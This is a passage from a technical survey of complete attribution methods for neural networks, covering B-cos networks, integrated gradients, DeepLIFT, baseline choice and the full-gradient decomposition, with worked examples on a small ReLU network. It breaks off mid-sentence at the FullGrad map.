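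Hesse and colleagues advise checking how much accuracy each network would lose before removing its biases. They also warn that the method's built-in zero baseline gives a feature with a value near zero an attribution near zero, even if the network relies on that value being low. Ancona and colleagues explain the underlying ambiguity, which is that zero is both a placeholder for a missing feature and a value that a feature can really have.

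### B-cos networks

The design that Böhle and colleagues propose, the B-cos network, also has no biases, but it changes the unit itself. An ordinary weighted sum w·x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit rescales its weights to length one, written ŵ, and multiplies the sum by a power of that cosine:

B-cos(x) = (ŵ·x)·|cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

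With B = 1 this is a plain weighted sum. With a larger B, the output shrinks when x points in a different direction from the weights. The output is at most the length of x, and equals it only when x and the weights point the same way. The unit is nonlinear for B above 1, so the network doesn't need ReLUs.

Once the input is known, the cosine factor is simply a number. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrices of successive layers combine into one, so that

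f(x) = W(x)·x

The matrix W(x) has one row per class. Multiplying each entry of a row by the corresponding input value gives contributions that add up to that class's logit. To keep this sum exact, Böhle and colleagues also remove the learned constant from every normalisation layer and the stored mean from batch normalisation. In their vision transformers, however, contributions from the image alone are incomplete because the models add position information to the image as constants.

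The matrix W(x) is not the gradient, so the B-cos contributions differ from gradient times input, although both are complete for a plain stack of B-cos layers. Gradient times input is complete by Euler's theorem, since a B-cos unit is nonnegatively homogeneous because scaling x doesn't change its direction. For example, a single unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) outputs 4/√5 ≈ 1.79 at the input (2, 1). Its B-cos contributions are (1.79, 0), while gradient times input is about (2.15, −0.36), and both add up to 1.79. The B-cos contributions are computed with the cosine held fixed, so the contribution of x2 is zero, although increasing x2 turns the input away from the weights and lowers the output.

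The argument for W(x) is that people can interpret it. Training rewards a large logit for the correct class, and the units can produce one only if their weights align with the input, so the rows of W(x) come to resemble the objects in the images. A larger B strengthens this effect but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5. On ImageNet with a standard training schedule, B-cos versions of convolutional networks scored 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points below the conventional ones.

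Böhle and colleagues tested the attributions on three-by-three grids of images from different classes. They measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on its own image, which would be 11% if the attribution were spread evenly. The figure was 90.2% for the B-cos ResNet-50. Integrated gradients reached 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on the conventional ResNet-50. Integrated gradients is also complete, relative to its baseline, so completeness can't explain the difference of about 33 points between the two methods on the B-cos network.

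### Biases that networks rebuild from the input

Böhle and colleagues found that explicit biases can decide a prediction. In small B-cos networks with biased batch normalisation, the bias terms accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits. Removing the explicit biases did not always remove their effect, because some networks learned to use the image borders instead. In these networks, every class received large positive contributions from a border region such as the top edge, and negative contributions from the object lowered the logits of the wrong classes. The attributions were complete and reflected the computation correctly, but they highlighted the border of every image.

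Any input that always has the same value can act as a bias. Suppose the example network has a third input, x3, that always equals 1:

2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3) + 2·x3

This network has no biases and gives the same outputs as the original. At (2, 1, 1), gradient times input is (2, 3, −1), which adds up to 4. The old offset of −1 is now the attribution to x3.

Images can also supply such constants. Böhle and colleagues encode each pixel by its red, green and blue values r, g and b together with 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b, so that dark pixels can contribute to the output. Since r and 1 − r add up to 1, a weighted sum with equal weights on the two gives the same constant whatever the pixel's color. Completeness guarantees that the attribution includes this constant, but as a contribution from that pixel.

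To fix this, they changed the training objective. The original one rewarded strongly negative logits for all the wrong classes, while the new one only requires those logits to be zero. This weakens the training incentive to raise every logit and then lower most of them. In the examples shown, the attributions moved from the borders to the objects.

### B-cos models of 2025 and 2026

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and two related language models into B-cos networks by removing all biases and training them further with B = 1.5. BERT's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech and by 4.2 points on film reviews. To test the attributions, they masked the words or word pieces with the highest attributions and measured how far the probability of the predicted class dropped. On the converted BERT, masking by B-cos contributions lowered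 this probability by 64 points on news, 75 on reviews and 60 on hate speech, compared with 27, 62 and 45 points for gradient times input. Gradient times input is not complete in these models because attention and layer normalisation break homogeneity.

A larger B caused a problem similar to the one at the image borders. At B = 2.5, more of the attribution in the hate-speech model went to the markers that open and close every text, and the model classified more texts as toxic. It classified 73.5% of texts containing the word "black" as toxic, compared with 52.9% for the conventional model. The labels marked 49.0% of these texts as toxic.

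*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the design to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *FaCT* (2025) uses it to explain predictions through learned concepts instead of pixels. It extracts the concepts with sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It leaves out the encoder's biases so that each concept's strength remains an exact sum.

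*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applies the design to graph neural networks, which process data, such as molecules, represented as nodes joined by edges. A prediction then splits into contributions from each node's features, provided that the network combines neighbouring nodes by summing them. On two sets of real molecules, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, it rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

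On three datasets where the relevant nodes are known, the B-cos contributions identified them better than integrated gradients did on a conventional network. The overlap scores (1 is a perfect match) were 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91 for B-cos, against 0.54, 0.83 and 0.63 for integrated gradients. Both the network and the attribution method differed, so the improvement could come from either or both. One of the datasets has edge attributes, such as chemical bond type. The B-cos network adds these to the node values as offsets, which the node contributions leave out, so the contributions need not add up to the whole output on that dataset.

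## Integrated gradients: completeness relative to a baseline

Gradient times input becomes complete if the network's biases are removed. Integrated gradients leaves the network unchanged, and its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline, rather than to f(x). It integrates the gradient along a path from x′ to the input x, whereas gradient times input uses only the gradient at x.

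### Definition and proof

Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from x′ to x. Its points are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. The attribution to input i is the change in that input multiplied by the average of its partial derivative along the line:

IGi(x) = (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

To prove completeness, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

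g′(α) = Σi (xi − xi′) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

In a ReLU network, g has a kink wherever the line passes from one linear region to another, and g′ doesn't exist there. The theorem still holds on each piece between kinks. Because g is continuous, the changes over the pieces add up to the total change. The kinks don't affect the integral because there are only finitely many of them.

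The proof needs the gradient to exist almost everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues only require it to exist almost everywhere in the input space, which is too weak because the whole line can lie on a boundary between linear regions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Every point on this line has x1 = x2, where the gradient does not exist, so integrated gradients is undefined.

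Software that uses the conventional slope of zero at the kink still returns an attribution. It returns (0, 1) if the network computes the maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), and (1, 0) if the network computes it as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1). Both attributions add up to 1, but they differ for the same function, which violates implementation invariance.

Nearby inputs on opposite sides of such a line can also get very different attributions. For the same function, the attribution is (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that in networks with ReLU or max functions there may be no limit on how fast the attributions change with the input. It derives a limit for the case where the gradient changes at a bounded rate.

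### A finite sum over regions

In a piecewise-linear network the gradient is constant within each region, so the integral is a finite sum. Each region that the line crosses contributes its gradient, weighted by the share of the line inside it.

In the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α) for α from 0 to 1. Unit A has pre-activation 3α − 1, so it switches on at α = 1/3. Unit B is on throughout because its pre-activation, α + 1, is always positive on this line.

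| Part of the line | Share of the line | Gradient | Contribution to x1 | Contribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | (−1, 1) | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| α from 1/3 to 1 | 2/3 | (1, 3) | 4/3 | 2 |
| Whole line | 1 | – | 2/3 | 7/3 |

The attribution (2/3, 7/3) adds up to 3, which is the output of 4 minus the baseline output of 1.

Gradient times input is (2, 3) at this point, so integrated gradients attributes 4/3 less to x1 and 2/3 less to x2. These differences sum to −2, which is the change in the total offset from 1 in the baseline's region to −1 in the input's region. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients always equals gradient times input plus each input's share of this change. Here the whole change comes from unit A switching on. Moving from the baseline to the input raises A's pre-activation by 2 through x1 and by 1 through x2, so the two inputs share the −2 in the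 ratio 2 to 1. If no unit switches along the line, as in a bias-free network, the offset doesn't change and integrated gradients equals gradient times input.

### A sign flip inside one region

The input (1, 0.5) lies in the same linear region as (2, 1), and the local slope for x1 is +1 at both. But unit A switches on only two thirds of the way along the line from the baseline to (1, 0.5), so the average gradient is (−1/3, 5/3) and the attribution is (−1/3, 5/6). The two components add up to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, as completeness requires, but x1 now has a negative attribution.

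Throughout this region, the attribution to x1 is

x1 · (1 − 2/(x1 + x2))

For positive x1, the attribution to x1 changes sign on the line x1 + x2 = 2, although no unit switches there and the network computes the same linear function on both sides. The sign depends on how much of the path from the baseline lies in the previous region, where the slope for x1 is −1.

The attribution of −1/3 to x1 reflects the average slope with respect to x1 along a particular path from the baseline. It does not predict the effect of changing x1 slightly or removing it. Raising x1 slightly from (1, 0.5) raises the output, since the local slope is +1, and resetting x1 to zero leaves the output unchanged at f(0, 0.5) = 1.5.

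OpenBox's decision features, by contrast, are the same at both inputs but aren't complete. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a saliency map can't, in general, satisfy both completeness and weak dependence.

### Exact computation and the error of sampling

Most software approximates the integral by sampling the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that makes it possible to compute the integral exactly by finding every point where the line enters a new region.

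ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time. A weighted sum plus a bias turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it adds no division points. At a ReLU layer, the algorithm finds where each pre-activation crosses zero. If a pre-activation runs from q at one end of the segment to r at the other, the algorithm computes the crossing point as the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along, and discards it if the fraction is below 0 or above 1. In the example network, A runs from −1 to 2 and crosses at 1/3. B runs from 1 to 2, which gives −1, so it doesn't cross.

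The algorithm passes each resulting piece through the next layer as a separate straight segment and maps any new crossing points back to the original line. For max pooling, it divides the segment wherever the position of the maximum changes. Once it has found all the pieces, it needs only one gradient from the middle of each to compute the sum.

For a network with l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to d^l. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that in practice most units don't switch along a given line, and that the algorithm often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

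Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to check the usual approximation on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with a black image as the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding samples until the attributions approximately add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sotoudeh and Thakur followed this advice and measured how far the individual attributions were from the exact ones. They also counted how many samples would bring the error down to 5%, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000.

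| Network | Mean error with the recommended number of samples | Average samples for 5% error, left sum | Average samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Average gradients for the exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45.34% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The left sum, which was the usual choice, takes the gradient at the start of each step. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends, needed fewer samples on average, but for every network it did worse on some images.

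These attributions passed the completeness check despite errors of 24% to 45%, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the total but remain in the individual attributions. An approximately correct total is therefore weak evidence that the approximation is accurate. As the last column shows, sampling is still useful because the exact result needs thousands of gradients per image, while a few hundred samples were usually enough for 5% error.

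### The axioms that single it out

Completeness doesn't determine the path from baseline to input, because integrating the gradient along any other path gives the same total. In the example network, changing x1 first and then x2 gives the attribution (0, 3), while changing x2 first gives (2, 1). Their average, (1, 2), is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change. These attributions all add up to 3, as does (2/3, 7/3).

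Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy a few axioms, and that among path methods only the straight-line path treats interchangeable inputs equally. Their argument relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project, where costs never fall when someone demands more and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neither condition holds for neural networks and give a counterexample to the first claim. Lerma and Lucas (2021) found counterexamples to the second.

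Lundstrom and Razaviyayn present a repaired argument. Besides completeness, its first step uses linearity and dummy, which are common in the literature, and non-decreasing positivity, which Lundstrom and colleagues introduced to rescue the claim:

- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the function receives zero.
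- Non-decreasing positivity: if moving inputs from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output, no attribution is negative.

The only attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and these axioms are averages over monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction. The Shapley value is also such an average, so further conditions are needed to single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each of the following combinations is enough.

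| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Integration along a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for analytic functions only | A rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

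Symmetry preservation requires equal attributions for two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines. Affine scale invariance requires that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the attributions unchanged. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one function's slope in input i is never greater than another function's slope in input j, the first function's attribution to i per unit of change in i is no greater than the second function's attribution to j per unit of change in j. For ReLU networks, the theorem uses a version of this axiom that allows for kinks.

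With a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the output of a product of powers among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. For x1^100·x2, it gives x1 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives each input half.

Proportionality requires that, when a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, each attribution be proportional to the input's value. Unit A of the example network is such a function, and its output at (2, 1) is 2. Integrated gradients divides this output into 4/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2, matching the 2 to 1 ratio of the inputs. The Shapley value divides it into 3/2 and 1/2, because x1 alone can switch the unit on and x2 alone can't.

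Whether that makes the Shapley value wrong depends on what the attribution is for. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network, and they think it unlikely that any attribution method is best for every purpose. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value splits it equally between x1 and x2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. The theorems show exactly which assumptions lead to integrated gradients, but they don't establish that those assumptions suit a given application.

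### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

DeepLIFT also explains f(x) − f(x′), but it needs only the units' activities at the two endpoints. Its Rescale rule replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its pre-activation, then passes these ratios backwards through the weights as if they were derivatives. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extends the rule to chains that mix neural networks with other models, preserving the total at every step of the chain.

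In the example network, A's pre-activation goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its ratio is 2/3. B's pre-activation and output both go from 1 to 2, so its ratio is 1. The attributions are

x1: 2 · (2 · 2/3 − 1 · 1) = 2/3

x2: 1 · (2 · 2/3 + 1 · 1) = 7/3

which match integrated gradients. This holds for every network with one hidden layer. Along the straight line, each pre-activation changes at a constant rate, so the average slope of the ReLU is exactly the change in output divided by the change in pre-activation. If a pre-activation is the same at both ends, the ratio is 0/0, and the match requires the unit's ordinary slope instead. Chen and colleagues set the ratio to zero in that case.

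In deeper networks the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (3, 1). Integrated gradients gives (3/2, −1/2) for both networks. The Rescale rule gives (3/2, −1/2) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Each pair sums to 1, so a completeness check can't detect the difference.

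The difference arises because the Rescale rule multiplies averages. In the second network, the inner unit that receives x1 − 1 switches on a third of the way along the line, and the outer unit switches on halfway. A change in x1 affects the output only while both are on, which is half of the line, so integrated gradients gives x1 3 · 1/2 = 3/2. The Rescale rule gives the inner unit a ratio of 2/3. It gives the outer unit a ratio of 1 because it uses only the endpoints of the outer pre-activation, which are 0 and 1, and ignores the dip below zero between them. The product of the ratios is 2/3, so x1 receives 3 · 2/3 = 2.

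Sundararajan and colleagues say that implementation invariance is lost because the chain rule fails for such ratios. But their formula has only one intermediate quantity, so the ratios cancel and the chain rule holds. It can fail only when a unit combines several signals, as the outer unit does here.

DeepLIFT takes much less compute than integrated gradients because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients as the difference between input and baseline shrinks. In a ReLU network, the two agree exactly when the baseline and input are in the same linear region, because each unit's ratio then equals its slope.

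### The choice of baseline

To achieve completeness, both methods require someone to choose the baseline x′. Integrated gradients is complete for every baseline for which it is defined, so completeness does not help choose one. The baseline's output, which is 1 in the example network, also remains unexplained.

Two baselines with the same output can still give different attributions. The example network outputs 1 at both (0, 0) and (2, 0), but moving the baseline from the first point to the second changes the attribution at (2, 1) from (2/3, 7/3) to (0, 3), because x1 no longer changes along the path. A near-zero score is therefore not enough to make a baseline suitable. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a microscope image altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. Using it as the baseline to explain an elephant image would leave traces of the microscope in the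 attributions, so they want the baseline to carry no signal at all.

That condition is hard to meet for images. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a black baseline gives a blackbird's black feathers exactly zero attribution. Chen and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 75.56% accurate. With a black baseline, DeepLIFT gave dark pixels little attribution, even in an image where they looked important, and integrated gradients showed the same bias. Averaging DeepLIFT's attributions over 1,000 random training images as baselines gave the dark pixels much more. The importance of these pixels was judged by eye, but the zero for exactly black pixels follows from the formula.

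Attributions averaged over several baselines satisfy a form of completeness, because they add up to f(x) minus the average output at the baselines. With (0, 0) and (1, 0) as baselines for the example network, the attributions at (2, 1) are (2/3, 7/3) and (1, 3). Their average is (5/6, 8/3), which adds up to 3.5, and this equals the output of 4 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. Averaging removes the dependence on any one baseline, but the user still has to choose the set of baselines, and the computation grows with the size of the set.

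Baselines are easiest to justify when the comparison is meaningful. Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are complete, but the choice of baselines determines which question each one answers. An epidemiologist would usually want the second. Photographs rarely have such an obvious comparison group, and a black image may be little more than a convenient default. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the baseline with the attributions.

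## Full-gradients: giving every bias its own contribution

Unlike integrated gradients, the full-gradient decomposition needs no baseline. It keeps the gradient-times-input terms and adds a separate contribution for every bias in the network, so that all the terms sum to f(x). Srinivas and Fleuret introduced it together with a theorem intended to show that attributions to the inputs alone are not enough.

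### The impossibility theorem

According to the theorem, no saliency map, meaning an attribution with exactly one number per input, can in general have two desirable properties at once. One is weak dependence, which means that within a linear region the map depends only on the region's weights w and constant c. The map is therefore constant within each region, as OpenBox's decision features are.

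The other is a broader form of completeness. Instead of requiring the numbers in the map S(x) to add up to the output, Srinivas and Fleuret require only that some rule φ recover the output from the map and the input:

φ(S(x), x) = f(x)

The same rule must work for every network f and every input x. "Recoverability" is a clearer name for this property, because addition is only one possible rule. Another rule multiplies each number in the map by the corresponding input and adds the products, which recovers the output of a bias-free ReLU network from its gradient.

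In the proof, weak dependence makes the map a function of the region's D + 1 parameters, which are D weights, one per input, and a constant. The map has only D numbers, so Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that two different affine functions, w·x + c and w′·x + c′, must share the same map. Given that map and any x in the region, the rule φ would have to return the values of both functions. The functions would then agree throughout an open region and so be identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

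A second part of the proof covers the baseline version, in which the rule has to recover f(x) − f(x′) from the maps at the input and the baseline. This difference depends on the 2D weights of the two regions and on the difference between their constants, but the two maps together have only 2D entries. Srinivas and Fleuret note that f(x) − f(x′) is still recoverable if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, where the constants cancel.

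### Testing the proof

The counting step has a gap, because a single real number can encode two. For D = 1, interleaving the digits of w = 0.31 and c = 0.72 gives 0.3712, from which we can recover both numbers. Negative numbers and numbers above 1 need a more careful encoding, but one-to-one maps from D + 1 real numbers to D exist. A saliency map built this way would have both properties as stated, but its values couldn't be interpreted as measures of importance.

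The theorem does hold for any saliency map that changes continuously with w and c, because a standard result in topology says that a continuous map from D + 1 dimensions to D can't be one-to-one. Continuity is a mild condition here, since people are supposed to compare saliency values by size.

If attributions must add up to the output, the conflict can be proved without counting. Weak dependence keeps their sum constant throughout a region, but the output varies there unless the gradient is zero. The example network outputs 4 at (2, 1) and 5 at (3, 1), which lie in the same region, so no single list of attributions can add up to both. Subtracting the output at a fixed baseline doesn't help, because the difference varies just as much.

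The two versions of the conflict have different causes. The requirement that attributions add up to the output conflicts with weak dependence even for f(x) = 2x, which has no bias. The attribution 2 is constant and the attribution 2x adds up, but no attribution does both. Recoverability conflicts with weak dependence only because of the constant c, so listing c alongside the gradient resolves that conflict. The pair (w, c) is the same throughout a region, and w·x + c returns the output. The weights and constant that OpenBox computes already had both properties, although Srinivas and Fleuret call full-gradients the first proposed representation with both. Full-gradients also break c down by unit.

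In the published reviews of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper, one reviewer objected that the broader definition is empty, because choosing φ to be the network itself makes every map complete. The published definition avoids this by requiring the same φ to work for all networks.

The same reviewer objected that the function illustrating the theorem doesn't seem to be continuous. The function equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. It is discontinuous, since it drops from 4 at (1, 1) to 0 at (1.01, 1), so no ReLU network can compute it. With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4), so the more important input changes from x2 to x1 even though the function has the same slopes at both points.

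The jumps also make integrated gradients incomplete for this function. At (2, 3) the attributions are about (3.67, 4.5), which add up to 8.17, while the output is 9. The published figures add up because all the points lie on the diagonal, where the function has no jump. The general point still holds, since the continuous example network shows the same effect when its attribution to x1 changes sign inside one region.

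### Biases as weights on constant inputs

The decomposition follows from a standard trick for linear models. Give every bias its own extra input, fixed at 1, and treat the bias as the weight on that input. The outputs stay the same, but the network now has D + F inputs, where F is the number of biases, and no biases of its own. It is therefore nonnegatively homogeneous, and Euler's theorem makes gradient times input complete with respect to its output:

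f(x) = Σi xi·∂f/∂xi + Σj uj·∂f/∂uj

Here uj = 1 is the extra input that belongs to the bias bj. This input affects the network only by adding bj·uj to one pre-activation zj, so the derivative with respect to uj is bj·∂f/∂zj. The bias is also added directly to zj, so ∂f/∂zj is the same as ∂f/∂bj. Substituting gives

f(x) = Σi xi·∂f/∂xi + Σj bj·∂f/∂bj

The first sum is gradient times input. Each term of the second sum is one bias's contribution, and these terms add up to the total offset c.

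In the example network at (2, 1), raising unit A's bias by a small amount raises the output twice as much, because the output weight on A is 2. A's bias is −1, so it contributes 2·(−1) = −2. Unit B has output weight −1 and bias 1, which gives −1. The output bias of 2 passes straight through and contributes 2. With the input part of (2, 3), the full list is

2 + 3 − 2 − 1 + 2 = 4

In the bias-free network with a third input x3 = 1, x3 received the whole offset of −1 because all three biases shared that constant input. Giving each bias its own constant input splits the −1 into contributions of −2, −1 and 2.

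Treating biases as inputs predates Srinivas and Fleuret's 2019 paper. A reviewer of that paper listed three papers from 2016 and 2017 that had done so to make gradient times input complete, and credited Srinivas and Fleuret with extending the idea to implicit biases. The extension also covers smooth activation functions, by counting the activation's output minus its derivative times its input as another offset.

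### How the bias contributions change between inputs

| Unit A | Unit B | From A's bias | From B's bias | From the output bias | Total offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| on | off | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| off | on | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The table gives the bias contributions in each region of the example network. They are constant within a region because ∂f/∂bj is a sum of products of weights along paths through units that are on, and these paths change only when a unit switches. Full-gradients, which pair the gradient with the bias contributions, therefore have weak dependence. Multiplying the gradient by the input turns this pair into a list that adds up to f(x), but the list's input entries vary within the region. The one-line proof therefore still applies to full-gradients. They combine weak dependence with recoverability, but any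 list that adds up to f(x) has to vary within a region.

The second row contains the cancellation that occurs at (0, 2), which the pair (w, c) can't show.

The contributions jump at the boundaries between linear regions. A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper gave this as a reason to doubt that weak dependence is desirable, and referred to an example from the work on DeepLIFT. For the function ReLU(x − 10), the input x = 9.99 gives an output of 0, and both the input and the bias contribute 0. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the input contributes 10.01 and the bias −10. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline attributes exactly 0.01 to the input at x = 10.01.

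The jumps are unavoidable when reporting true local derivatives, and how much they matter depends on the use. Someone studying the network's response to tiny changes needs to know that the slope has changed from 0 to 1, but someone comparing the explanations of two nearly identical images would find the jump misleading.

### Saturation

A network is saturated with respect to an input when changing that input slightly does not change the output. Srinivas and Fleuret take the function a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1, the one-ReLU example that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against plain gradients. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so the function outputs 1. The full-gradient decomposition attributes 1 to a, 0 to b and 0 to x.

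Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this is better than introducing a baseline, because the result doesn't depend on which baseline someone chooses. The decomposition also accounts for the whole output. But x still gets zero credit, so the decomposition still fails sensitivity relative to a baseline. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 gives x the full credit of 1, which is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the value of x mattered.

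The decomposition also changes abruptly when the function saturates. At x = 0.5, the input contributes 0.5, a contributes 1 and b contributes −1, for an output of 0.5. Once x passes 1, x and b both contribute 0.

### Zero contribution from an important bias

A bias contribution measures a rate of change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the bias. The two agree when the removal doesn't switch any unit. At (2, 1), setting A's bias to zero raises the example network's output from 4 to 6, which matches the bias's contribution of −2.

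At (0.5, 0.25), A has a pre-activation of −0.25 and is off, so its bias contributes zero. Without that bias, the pre-activation would be 0.75, A would turn on, and the output would rise from 0.75 to 2.25. The decomposition is exact at this input, yet it assigns nothing to a parameter whose removal changes the output by 1.5. The same applies to every unit that is off only because of its bias, and negative biases commonly serve as thresholds in this way.

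### Sensitivity to the parameters

An explanation should change when the network's parameters change in a way that affects the output. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a sanity check: replace trained parameters with random ones and see whether the saliency map changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show that gradients can fail it. In the network

f(x) = w1·ReLU(w0·x + b0) + b1

the gradient doesn't depend on b1 at all, and it doesn't respond to small changes in b0 unless they switch the unit. Randomizing b1 can change every output without changing a single gradient.

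Full-gradients avoid this failure. The output is a fixed combination of the input, the gradient and the bias contributions, so any parameter change that alters the output at x must also alter the gradient or at least one bias contribution. In the network above, the contribution of b1 is b1 itself, so changing b1 changes the full-gradients.

Srinivas and Fleuret state that full-gradients change if and only if the output does. At a single input, however, the full-gradients can change while the output stays the same. At (0, 2), for instance, the example network's output doesn't depend on A's weight on x1, because x1 is zero, but the gradient with respect to x1 does. This extra sensitivity is harmless, since it concerns how the network behaves at neighbouring inputs.

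### Offsets from batch normalization

In practical image classifiers, many of the bias terms come from batch normalization. At test time, a batch normalization layer adds the constant t − g·m/s, where t is an ordinary bias parameter, g is the learned scale, and m and s are the stored mean and standard deviation. The contribution of t, and of the implicit bias −g·m/s, is its value times the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer's output.

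Suppose g = 2, s = 4, m = 6 and t = 1, and that this derivative is 3. The explicit bias contributes 3 and the implicit bias contributes −9, so the layer's total is −6. Code that included only bias parameters would give 3, which has the wrong sign and leaves the sum off by 9. Srinivas and Fleuret often found implicit biases much larger than explicit ones, so omitting them could easily outweigh everything else in the list.

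Merging a batch-normalization layer with the neighbouring convolution replaces several biases with one. The individual bias contributions therefore depend on how the network is written, but their total does not.

### One backward pass and a check

The decomposition costs about as much as an ordinary gradient. Training already requires the derivative of a loss with respect to every bias, and the same procedure works with a class's logit in place of the loss:

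1. Switch the network to its test-time mode, so that batch normalization uses stored constants.
2. Run the input forward and record the pre-activations and the chosen logit.
3. Run backward from the logit to get its derivative with respect to every pre-activation and every input.
4. Multiply each bias, including the implicit ones, by the derivative at its unit, and each input by its own derivative.
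5. Add everything up and compare the total with the logit.

In the example network at (2, 1), the backward pass gives derivatives of 1 at the output unit, 2 at A and −1 at B, and then the gradient (1, 3). These are all the derivatives needed for the decomposition.

A convolutional channel adds the same bias at every position of the image, and the derivative that software stores for this bias is the sum of the derivatives at all positions. Multiplying this sum by the bias gives the correct total for the channel. Mapping the contributions across the image requires the derivative at each position, so the code has to read the derivatives with respect to the pre-activations.

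In the final comparison, the two numbers should be equal apart from rounding error. Any larger gap points to a mistake, such as a missing normalization offset or a smooth activation function treated as ReLU. Idiap's *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps* (2019), the reference code, performs this check automatically when a user sets up the method for a network. A separate call returns the input gradient and the bias contributions for a chosen image and class.

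### From the decomposition to the FullGrad map

The full list is far too long to read. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 input values, the image classifier VGG-16 has about 13.5 million convolutional units, each with its own bias contribution. A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper questioned whether such a representation was useful, since a list of every unit's activity could also count as an explanation, though not a useful one. Most applications the reviewer could think of needed an explanation in terms of the input.

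For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the contributions into a single heatmap, the FullGrad map. Each channel of a convolutional layer has a unit at every position of a grid laid over the image. The bias is the same across the grid, but the derivatives differ, so the channel's bias contributions form a small picture. Since each unit responds to a patch of the image rather than to one pixel, they interpret its contribution as the importance of a group of pixels. They expect the bias contributions to add something that gradient times input misses, mainly because a group of pixels, such as a bicycle's wheel, can matter even when each pixel in it hardly does.

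The map is

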